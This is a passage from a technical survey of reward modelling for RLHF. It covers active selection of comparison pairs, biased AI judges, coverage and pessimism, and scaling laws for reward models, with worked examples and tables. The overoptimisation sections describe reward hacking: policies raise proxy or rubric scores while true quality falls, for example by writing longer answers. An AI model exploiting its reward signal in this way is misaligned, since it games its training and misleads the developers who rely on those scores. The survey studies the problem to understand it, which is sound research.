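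An earlier experiment offers separate evidence that choosing pairs can help. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty estimates to choose pairs and reached high performance with far fewer comparisons. They updated only the reward model and kept the language model fixed, so none of the reduction came from an improving policy.

Asghari and colleagues simulated a rater that turned its scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Their reward model assumes the same formula, so disagreement among the 100 networks could come from a lack of data, but not from a preference cycle or a wrong link function. Real raters might also answer less carefully on pairs chosen because the networks disagree about them.

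Results from simulated robotics give some reason for concern. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random when training a four-legged robot to walk. But the algorithms they tested, which used this kind of selection, often performed poorly when the simulated rater made errors, either at a fixed 10% rate or through Bradley-Terry noise.

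The largest claim in the DeepMind paper is that its method would match a billion offline labels with a million online ones, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method and extended both curves. The offline curve has to reach 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset they used. The result is also sensitive to b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels, a thousandfold saving at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%, which no experiment at this scale can confirm.

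### What would reconcile the results

The two studies mostly address different questions. Unlike DeepMind's offline baseline, Oh and colleagues' random baseline already benefits from using the current policy's responses. The right comparison for their finding is therefore the difference between DeepMind's online and information-directed methods, not the tenfold saving.

The active rules also select nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Oh and colleagues selected the pairs with the largest implied score gap, whose order the policy already predicts most confidently. If the implied gap is 3 and correct, raters confirm the prediction 95% of the time. DeepMind's rule would select such a pair only if its networks disagreed about it. The large-gap rule's failure is therefore little evidence against choosing pairs on which the model is uncertain.

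The training methods also use labels differently. In DPO, a label trains the policy only on the pair that the rater compared. In DeepMind's system, a label improves a reward model, which then scores many responses that no rater has seen, so an informative label can have a wider effect. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive with their online method.

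An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same policy on the same prompts with DPO and with a reward model, and comparing random pairs, pairs with the largest gap and pairs with the most disagreement within each method. If choosing by disagreement beat random selection under both methods, Oh and colleagues' result would mainly be due to their selection rule. If it helped only with a reward model, the training method would be the more likely explanation. Human raters would have to provide at least some of the labels to show whether the saving holds outside a simulator.

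### Biased AI judges

Both studies treated an AI rater's choices as the truth. When AI labels replace human ones, active selection can increase their average bias. Suppose an AI rater overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and underrates them by 10 points on conversation prompts. In an even mix the errors cancel, so a developer who checked the rater against human choices on that mix would find no average bias toward long answers. If an active rule then takes 80% of its comparisons from coding and the rest from conversation, the rater overrates long answers by 6 points on average.

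Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the design. Their model adds a judge-specific term to the Bradley-Terry score gap and estimates it together with the human reward. With one reward weight and one bias coefficient, the information left about the human reward is

A − C²/D.

A is the information the labels would provide if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. The information that remains is A − C²/D. A design with A = 10, D = 10 and C = 9 looks informative but leaves only 10 − 81/10 = 1.9, while one with A = 6, D = 10 and C = 2 leaves 6 − 4/10 = 5.6. The NAOD method chooses comparisons for the information that remains, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy.

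Du and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a lower worst-case policy risk near the true parameters in the limit, for a given design, and they construct an estimator that reaches this limit. NAOD then chooses the design with the lowest limit. The theorem assumes that the developer already knows which features of a comparison the judge's bias depends on. If the developer has to learn these from m earlier comparisons, the risk with n new judge labels becomes approximately

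Φ/n + K/m,

where Φ and K depend on the design. NAOD minimises Φ but can have a larger K.

In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, NAOD, the asymptotically better design, did worse than a design that ignored the overlap between reward and bias when there were few earlier comparisons. The two were about equal when the number of earlier comparisons was close to 960, and NAOD was better with twice that many.

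Du and colleagues also tested NAOD on comparisons from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of human and judge labels. Policy regret measures how far a policy falls short of a reference policy fitted to separate human data.

| Selection rule | Policy regret, in thousandths | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
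| Predictions closest to 50% | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced regret by more than half compared with random selection, but its accuracy on human choices was only 0.05 percentage points higher. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% was worse than collecting no new labels. This is probably because the two responses in many of these pairs have similar features, so labeling them provides little information about the reward weights and leaves the judge's bias with more influence. All the methods relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, many more than the 32 to 512 new human labels in each test.

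## From an accurate reward estimate to a good policy

Most of the theorems so far concern scores, but developers collect comparisons to train a policy. A reward model can have a small error and order new pairs well, yet still produce a bad policy. Training pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest scores, including some whose scores are too high by mistake.

### Four measures of success

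Researchers judge the result in four different ways:

- Weighted error is the root-mean-square error in score gaps over the pairs in the training data. A pair that raters compared 1,000 times counts 1,000 times.
- Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Benchmarks report this.
- True reward is the average true score of the trained policy's responses. Experiments usually estimate it with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human raters.
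- Shortfall is the best policy's average true score minus the trained policy's.

The shortfall depends on which policy counts as best. Zhu and colleagues compare with a policy that always gives the response with the highest true score. Shi and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the initial policy, so their best policy stays closer to it. Nobody can search every response a language model could write, so experiments usually report the gain over the initial policy instead of the shortfall.

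A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, stretching the true scores increases weighted error without reducing accuracy. A small weighted error with a bad policy is more dangerous because the usual checks don't detect it.

### A small error and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues construct such a case with one prompt and four responses, here called A, B, C and D. Two features determine the scores, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

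| Response | Features | True score | Estimated score in the unlucky case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Raters compare A with B in n − 1 of the n comparisons and B with C in the remaining one. They never compare D with anything. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of that feature's weight is based on n − 1 comparisons and approaches 0.1 as n grows. B and C differ only in the first feature, so the estimate of its weight depends on a single answer.

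C's true score is 1 higher than B's, so the rater picks B 27% of the time. When the rater picks B, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows. The MLE of that weight is therefore the highest value that the limit on the weight vector's length allows, about 1.36, although the true value is −1. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated score, then chooses A, whose true score is 1.0 below D's. The table shows the four measures for this case.

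| Measure | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 0.031 | 0.0031 |
| Accuracy on pairs drawn like the training pairs | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Accuracy on all six possible pairs | 33% | 33% |
| True reward | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Shortfall | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The weighted error shrinks because the misleading comparison counts for only 1/n of the average. Checking against held-out labels wouldn't help, because raters prefer A to B just 52.5% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with barely half the labels. Still, the policy does worse than picking a response at random, which would average −0.45.

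The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy policy's expected shortfall for every n above 1. One step of the published proof is valid only for n above 500, but the result holds without it, because a direct calculation gives an expected shortfall of at least 0.26 for every n from 2 upwards.

The example is artificial because raters compare B with C only once, however large the dataset becomes. If those comparisons made up 1% of the data, there would be 100 of them at n = 10,000, and the chance of B winning at least half would be below one in 100,000. But responses in real preference data differ in so many ways that some of those differences probably remain rare at any realistic dataset size.

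### Pessimism and coverage

The pessimistic method described earlier chooses the policy with the best worst-case score. In this example, that means subtracting a penalty from each response's estimated score:

penalty = bound on the weighted error × coverage factor of the response.

If the bound's unstated constant is 1, the bound is about 46/√n at 95% confidence. The coverage factor is about √n for A and B, about 1 for D, and 0 for C, whose features are all zero. The penalty on A and B therefore stays at about 46 however many comparisons there are, while the penalty on D shrinks towards zero. With 10,000 comparisons, D's penalty of 0.46 exceeds its estimated score of 0.1, so the pessimistic policy gives C and falls short by only 0.1. Above about 216,000 comparisons, it gives D.

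Coverage doesn't depend simply on how often a response appears in the data. D never appears but has good coverage, because it differs from C only in a feature that raters compared n − 1 times. A appears in nearly every comparison but has poor coverage, because only the single comparison of B with C shows how A ranks against C and D.

The coverage factor also depends on a reference point. Zhu and colleagues allow the developer to subtract the same vector from every response's features, which changes the penalties but not the ranking. As a rule of thumb, they suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data. This rule fails in their own example, where the most common vector is that of B, the worst response. Measured from B, only A has good coverage, so the pessimistic policy gives A or B at every n and always falls short by at least 1.0. Pessimism protects the policy from doing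 worse than the reference response, but that helps little when the reference is B.

### Why neither is computable for a neural network

The coverage factor in the theorem depends on the features of the best policy's responses, which a developer doesn't know. But the theorem still holds if any other policy replaces the best one, and it then bounds how far the pessimistic policy falls short of that policy. So if only the last layer is trained, a developer could calculate the factor for a policy they already have.

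Training the whole network removes even this option. The features change during training, and for 8 billion weights the matrix in the formula has 6.4 × 10^19 entries. As with the efficiency bound, the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the directions, so the factor is infinite for any policy whose features extend outside the covered directions. Li and colleagues argue that real high-dimensional data rarely satisfy the coverage assumptions behind guarantees of this kind. The pessimistic penalty has the same problem, since it requires searching over every network that fits the comparisons about equally well.

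As substitutes, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations from other areas of reinforcement learning and the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy. This penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those in the data, where the reward model is more reliable. The theory thus gave a reason for a penalty that developers were already using.

Pessimism, however, penalises only the poorly covered directions, while the usual penalty applies to every departure from the initial policy. If the initial policy in the example gives all four responses equally often and the penalty weight is 1, the trained policy averages −0.74 in the unlucky case. This is better than the greedy policy's −0.9 but worse than the initial policy's −0.45.

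### Overoptimisation

In language models, this kind of failure appears as overoptimisation. As training raises the policy's score from the reward model, the true reward first rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against the proxies by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

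Let u be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: u × (α − β × u)

reinforcement learning: u × (α − β × log u)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at u = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 6.25, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

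Random error in the scores doesn't fully explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then favors high noise as much as high reward, so on average the true reward rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as error that grows as the policy changes.

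*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how this can happen in a small simulation. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's outputs but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with extra weight on comparisons typical of the current policy made it accurate again around that policy's outputs. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while standard training stagnated. The reward model became unreliable when only the policy had changed, which supports the theory's emphasis on coverage.

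Overoptimisation is still a problem in 2026, even where rubrics have replaced preference reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions, and its gold score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. By step 600 the gold score had fallen to about 28%, while the rubric score used for training had risen to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and says it can appear before the first full pass through the training data is complete.

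An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an error that adds the same constant to every score does no harm in best-of-n sampling. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization selects.

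The amount of data limits how far a developer can safely move the policy from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3. The derivation treats the scores of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and the experiments select or reweight responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

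The usual penalty can enforce such a limit, but it may have no advantage over stopping early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, policies that had moved the same distance got the same gold reward whatever the penalty, and a stronger penalty made that reward level off sooner. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. The result supports the theory's advice to limit the distance, but it doesn't support using a penalty to do so.

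### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. To check whether benchmark scores predict results in practice, they used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance.

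Benchmark scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as DPO's.

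Those figures are for reward models that matched the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's, or when the two started from different fine-tuned models. For this reason, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. Coverage theory predicts the effect of the prompts but has no term for the reward model's starting model, which had the larger effect.

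Best-of-16 sampling is also a less demanding test than reinforcement learning. It can't make any response more than 16 times as likely as it was under the initial policy, and it corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so the policy can move to responses unlike any in the benchmark.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better ArenaHard score. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while its response lengths were much more stable with the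 largest.

### Reward variance

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first pushes the policy towards the better response 100 times as hard.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the training time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as high. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower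 at raising the true reward than one that ranks nearly every pair of responses incorrectly.

That extreme case depends on the inaccurate model giving a very high score to one good response. In practice, developers can rescale scores that are all too close together, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They trained five of the models on different mixtures of the initial policy's responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth from the gold model by shrinking the differences between scores while keeping their order.

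| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

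After one pass of reinforcement learning with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than the gold model did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

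These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It shows more clearly that it matters which responses are used to measure accuracy. The model trained only on the dataset's responses would look best of the five on an ordinary benchmark, but it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses.

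High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy tested, but the gold reward didn't rise as much because the model's accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

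### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward model don't matter, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, a response's log-probability, up to a shared constant, grows at the rate

probability × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose a policy gives a bad response 50% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and a good one 5%, with true scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.275. Multiplying each response's probability by its score minus the average gives a rate of 0.10 for the mediocre response and 0.04 for the good one, so the policy at first moves mainly towards the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of 0, that response's rate becomes negative and the good response's rate rises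 to 0.05, so learning speeds up even though the reward model is less accurate.

Errors on very unlikely responses have little effect, but only if training is short. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1 and score errors are at most 1. Shang and colleagues then guarantee that such errors change the policy's probabilities by at most one percentage point over one unit of training time, if the affected responses start with a combined probability below about one in a million. The same guarantee over two units requires a starting probability below about one in 24 billion. An error that is harmless early in training may therefore matter later, which is consistent with true reward rising before it falls.

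Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. A more direct check is to have raters compare fresh responses from the policy at several points during training. Their judgments show whether the reward model still ranks the policy's current responses correctly. If raters also compare these responses with the initial policy's, the results show whether the true reward has started to fall.

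## How reward models improve with data in practice

A learning curve plots a reward model's performance against n, the number of comparisons in its training data. In theory, if the choice model is right and the number of parameters d stays fixed, the MLE's average loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by about d/(2n) when n is large. With d = 4,096, the excess is 0.05 at 40,500 comparisons and 0.025 at 81,000, so each doubling of the data reduces the loss by half as much as the one before. Most measured curves flatten more slowly than this, and some show no improvement as data is added.

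### Early measurements

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the training data raised the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size. This trend can't continue forever, because people disagree about which summary is better. On a sample of the comparisons, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

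Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data in their overoptimisation experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues found that the constants in the formulas for gold reward changed smoothly with proxy size, but they found no equally clean pattern for dataset size.

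Larger datasets improved the reward model because they contained more comparisons, not because they allowed more training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better.

### Fifteen million forum votes

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained each model for a single pass through the data and tracked its Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

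| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: well-written answers with errors or omissions | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective: answers with a known solution | No improvement | Mixed, worse on some hard tests | Improves |
| Subjective: choices by people or GPT-4 | No trend | No trend | No trend |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of comparisons, so each doubling cut it by about the same percentage. On the objective tests, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. A bound proportional to d/n would suggest the opposite if d counted every weight, since the largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest. A likely reason is that a larger language model starts with better features, so it learns more from the same comparisons.

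The subjective tests showed no improvement, partly because the models learned the tastes of StackExchange voters, which may differ from those of the test raters. More votes bring the reward model closer to the pseudo-true reward for the forum, but not to the preferences of people who use a chatbot.

Early in training, the models relied on answer length more than the voters did. They picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. When a test's raters favor long answers, a model's test loss can rise as it relies less on length.

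Wang and colleagues tried to control for style by predicting the test labels from length and formatting as well as the reward model's score. As training continued, this adjustment made a growing difference on crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels, but it made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed specific guidelines. Even with the adjustment, more training data did not improve results on the subjective tests. Style therefore explains some of the mismatch, but Wang and colleagues do not explain the rest.

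The best amount of data can also depend on how the developer judges the result. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, its results on AlpacaEval peaked at 600,000 training comparisons. On ArenaHard, which instructs its AI judge to look for concise answers, its results kept improving until about 10 million comparisons.

The forum data still helped as a starting point for training on other preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on three smaller datasets, with and without first training it on the forum data. Averaged over 18 reward-model tests, the forum training added 2.6 percentage points with the dataset of 7,000 comparisons, 1.2 points with 100,000 and 1.3 points with 800,000.

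### Better labels and more labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the clearest evidence that the number of comparisons can be a poor measure of a dataset's value. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, then on all of them together. The scores below are averages over seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, with 40,500 comparisons | 68.2 |
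| A public dataset with 700,000 comparisons | 68.7 |
| The best single public dataset | 69.4 |
| All the public datasets combined | 68.9 |
| 26 million curated pairs | 85.8 |
| The curated pairs plus corrected pairs from the 14 million rejected | 88.6 |

The combined datasets gave a score 0.5 points below that of the best single dataset. The difference may be noise, since three models that Liu and colleagues trained on similar samples differed by up to 0.6 points. But combining the datasets didn't produce the gain that a larger n should bring.

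An experiment on an earlier version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, separates the effects of quantity and curation. Over eight rounds of adding data, the score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels, and from 71.0 to 79.0 when human annotators and language models filtered out pairs whose labels they disagreed with. When they also put some of the removed pairs back with the labels reversed, the score reached 83.0. The score reached only 74.2 when language models and a reward model filtered the data without human guidance.

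Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above the initial model's. But a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

How the annotators worked also mattered. Their curation raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each pair. Both methods produce human labels, so a theorem stated only in terms of the number of labels doesn't capture the difference.

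Theory can account for some bad labels. Suppose each label has a fixed chance e of being reversed, whatever the responses contain. For closely matched responses, this multiplies the Fisher information per comparison by (1 − 2e)². More data still makes up for the errors, but if e is 0.2, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

The labeling errors in the Skywork collection don't seem to be random. In samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the final filter kept and with 92% of its reversals. If these rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and 14 million rejected ones, people would agree with only 59% of the original labels. If the errors were random, those 40 million labels would be worth about as much as 1.3 million clean ones, which should still be enough for steady improvement. The flat curve suggests that many errors had a common cause,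 such as AI labelers that favored the same style.

Adding labels that share an error can make an estimate worse. A hundred unbiased comparisons of two closely matched responses give an estimate of the score gap with a standard error of 0.2. Pooling them with a million labels from a source that overstates the gap by 0.5 would raise the error to about 0.5, because the biased labels greatly outnumber the unbiased ones.

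A reward model's score also depends on which forum its training pairs come from, even when the number of pairs is equal. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. Averaged over five groups of tests, the model scored 71.7 with StackExchange data, 62.8 with Quora data and 62.3 with Reddit data. It scored 71.6 when trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board, so the full site's wider range of topics does not explain its advantage.

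Liu and colleagues tested their models on automated benchmarks and against human judgments on a private set of comparisons. Their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, so the curation improved agreement with human judgments as well as benchmark scores.

Even correct labels can carry different amounts of information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) used a dataset in which four people judged every pair, and trained the reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs on which the annotators agreed more. This method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench 2. It saves money only if the developer already has several labels per pair, since one label can't show agreement. Annotators' own ratings of preference strength gave a gain too small to distinguish from chance,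 and response times did not help.

Accuracy also depends on how a developer builds each pair. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons, each built from 16 generated responses, produced the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons built from two. The larger groups required a quarter as many comparisons but twice as many generated responses. A reward model identified the best response in each group with little work, but asking a person to find the best of 16 would take far more work than an ordinary comparison.

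### A logarithmic law

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad and colleagues study how much true reward any policy could gain from M comparisons, however well it used them. Most preference learning theory instead bounds the error of an estimator.

In their model, the scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the scores or the prompt. A policy then picks a suitable response, but its KL divergence from an initial policy that ignores the scores can be at most K. Its expected gain over μ satisfies

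gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. If K is 5, the limit is 3.2 in both cases, and more comparisons can't raise it.

The main step in the proof is to count responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Because the scores are independent, the labels give no information about any response that wasn't compared, so the expected score of such a response is still μ. Even if the labels gave the exact score of every compared response, the policy could do no better than pick the best suitable one among them.

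The rest of the proof bounds the highest of m scores. Measure scores from μ, so that their mean is zero. Then for any positive number t,

e^(t × E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t × max)] ≤ m × e^(t²σ²/2).

The left inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The right one holds because the largest of m positive numbers is no greater than their sum, and each term has an average of e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

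E[max] ≤ log(m)/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 log m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log m). Setting m = 1 + 2pM gives the limit from the data. The extra 1 covers the case where no compared response is suitable. A similar argument gives the limit from K.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this bound. The policy is to choose about √(2M) responses and have raters compare every pair, which ranks all of them if the labels are exact. This covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so in the limit the policy's gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

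With noisy labels, the theorem has the same form, but its proof gives a useful bound only at impractically large sample sizes. Aouad and colleagues rank the responses by the share of comparisons they win and bound the reward lost through ranking mistakes. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with score gaps measured in units of σ, the bound on the loss stays above one standard deviation until M reaches about 10^70. Any evidence that the law holds for real datasets with noisy labels therefore has to come from experiments.

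### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Another language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For best-of-N sampling, they chose the N that gave the highest average gold reward, so overoptimisation could not lower the result. They also tried reweighting the responses, which approximates the best policy under the usual penalty.

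The bound suggests that the peak gold reward should rise with √log M when data are the limiting factor. Aouad and colleagues fitted this curve and three alternatives to the results, each with a free starting level and slope. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

| Proxy and test | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
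| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Both logarithmic curves, √log M and log M, fit much better than the other two. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √log M over log M for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies. For the smallest proxy, the tests couldn't distinguish the two curves in any setting, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better.

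Noise changed 33.6% of the labels and lowered the R² of the √log M curve to between 0.947 and 0.963. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% therefore leaves out the noisy settings, which most resemble human preference data. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

√log M and log M are hard to tell apart over this range because they have nearly the same shape. If both curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by much more than 4% of the total rise. They diverge further out, and with 100 times as much data, log M predicts a further rise equal to 74% of the rise already measured, while √log M predicts 59%.

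The alternatives that Aouad and colleagues tested also leave out the curve that most preference learning theory predicts, in which performance approaches a ceiling and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√M. That curve would complete 83% of its rise by about 13,400 comparisons, while √log M would complete 54%. If the results followed √log M exactly, the 1/√M curve would fit them with an R² of about 0.89 at the ten dataset sizes used for the smallest proxy. The measured R² of 0.992 for √log M is therefore evidence against the 1/√M curve. But if the gap shrank much more slowly, as M^(−0.05), the curve would be almost impossible to distinguish from √log M over the measured range.

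The law's good fit doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. In the model, comparisons provide no information about responses that raters never saw. But the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts with new responses, so all the gain came from generalisation. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts, but the model doesn't describe how they do so. It also assumes normally distributed scores, and the gold scores were skewed for all four prompts they examined.

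The design also mixes the effects of data and training time. Each update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest run had one update and the largest had 500. Training for more passes on a small dataset, as Gao and colleagues did, would show how much of the curve comes from extra training. Every prompt also had 300 comparisons, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding comparisons on the same prompts.

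Despite these limitations, using a limit theorem to find a curve worth testing is better than taking its guarantee at face value. The theorem suggested an unusual shape, which fit the data better than clear alternatives across a 500-fold range of dataset sizes. However, the raters were simulated, and human labels could produce a different curve.

### Measuring a learning curve with nested subsets

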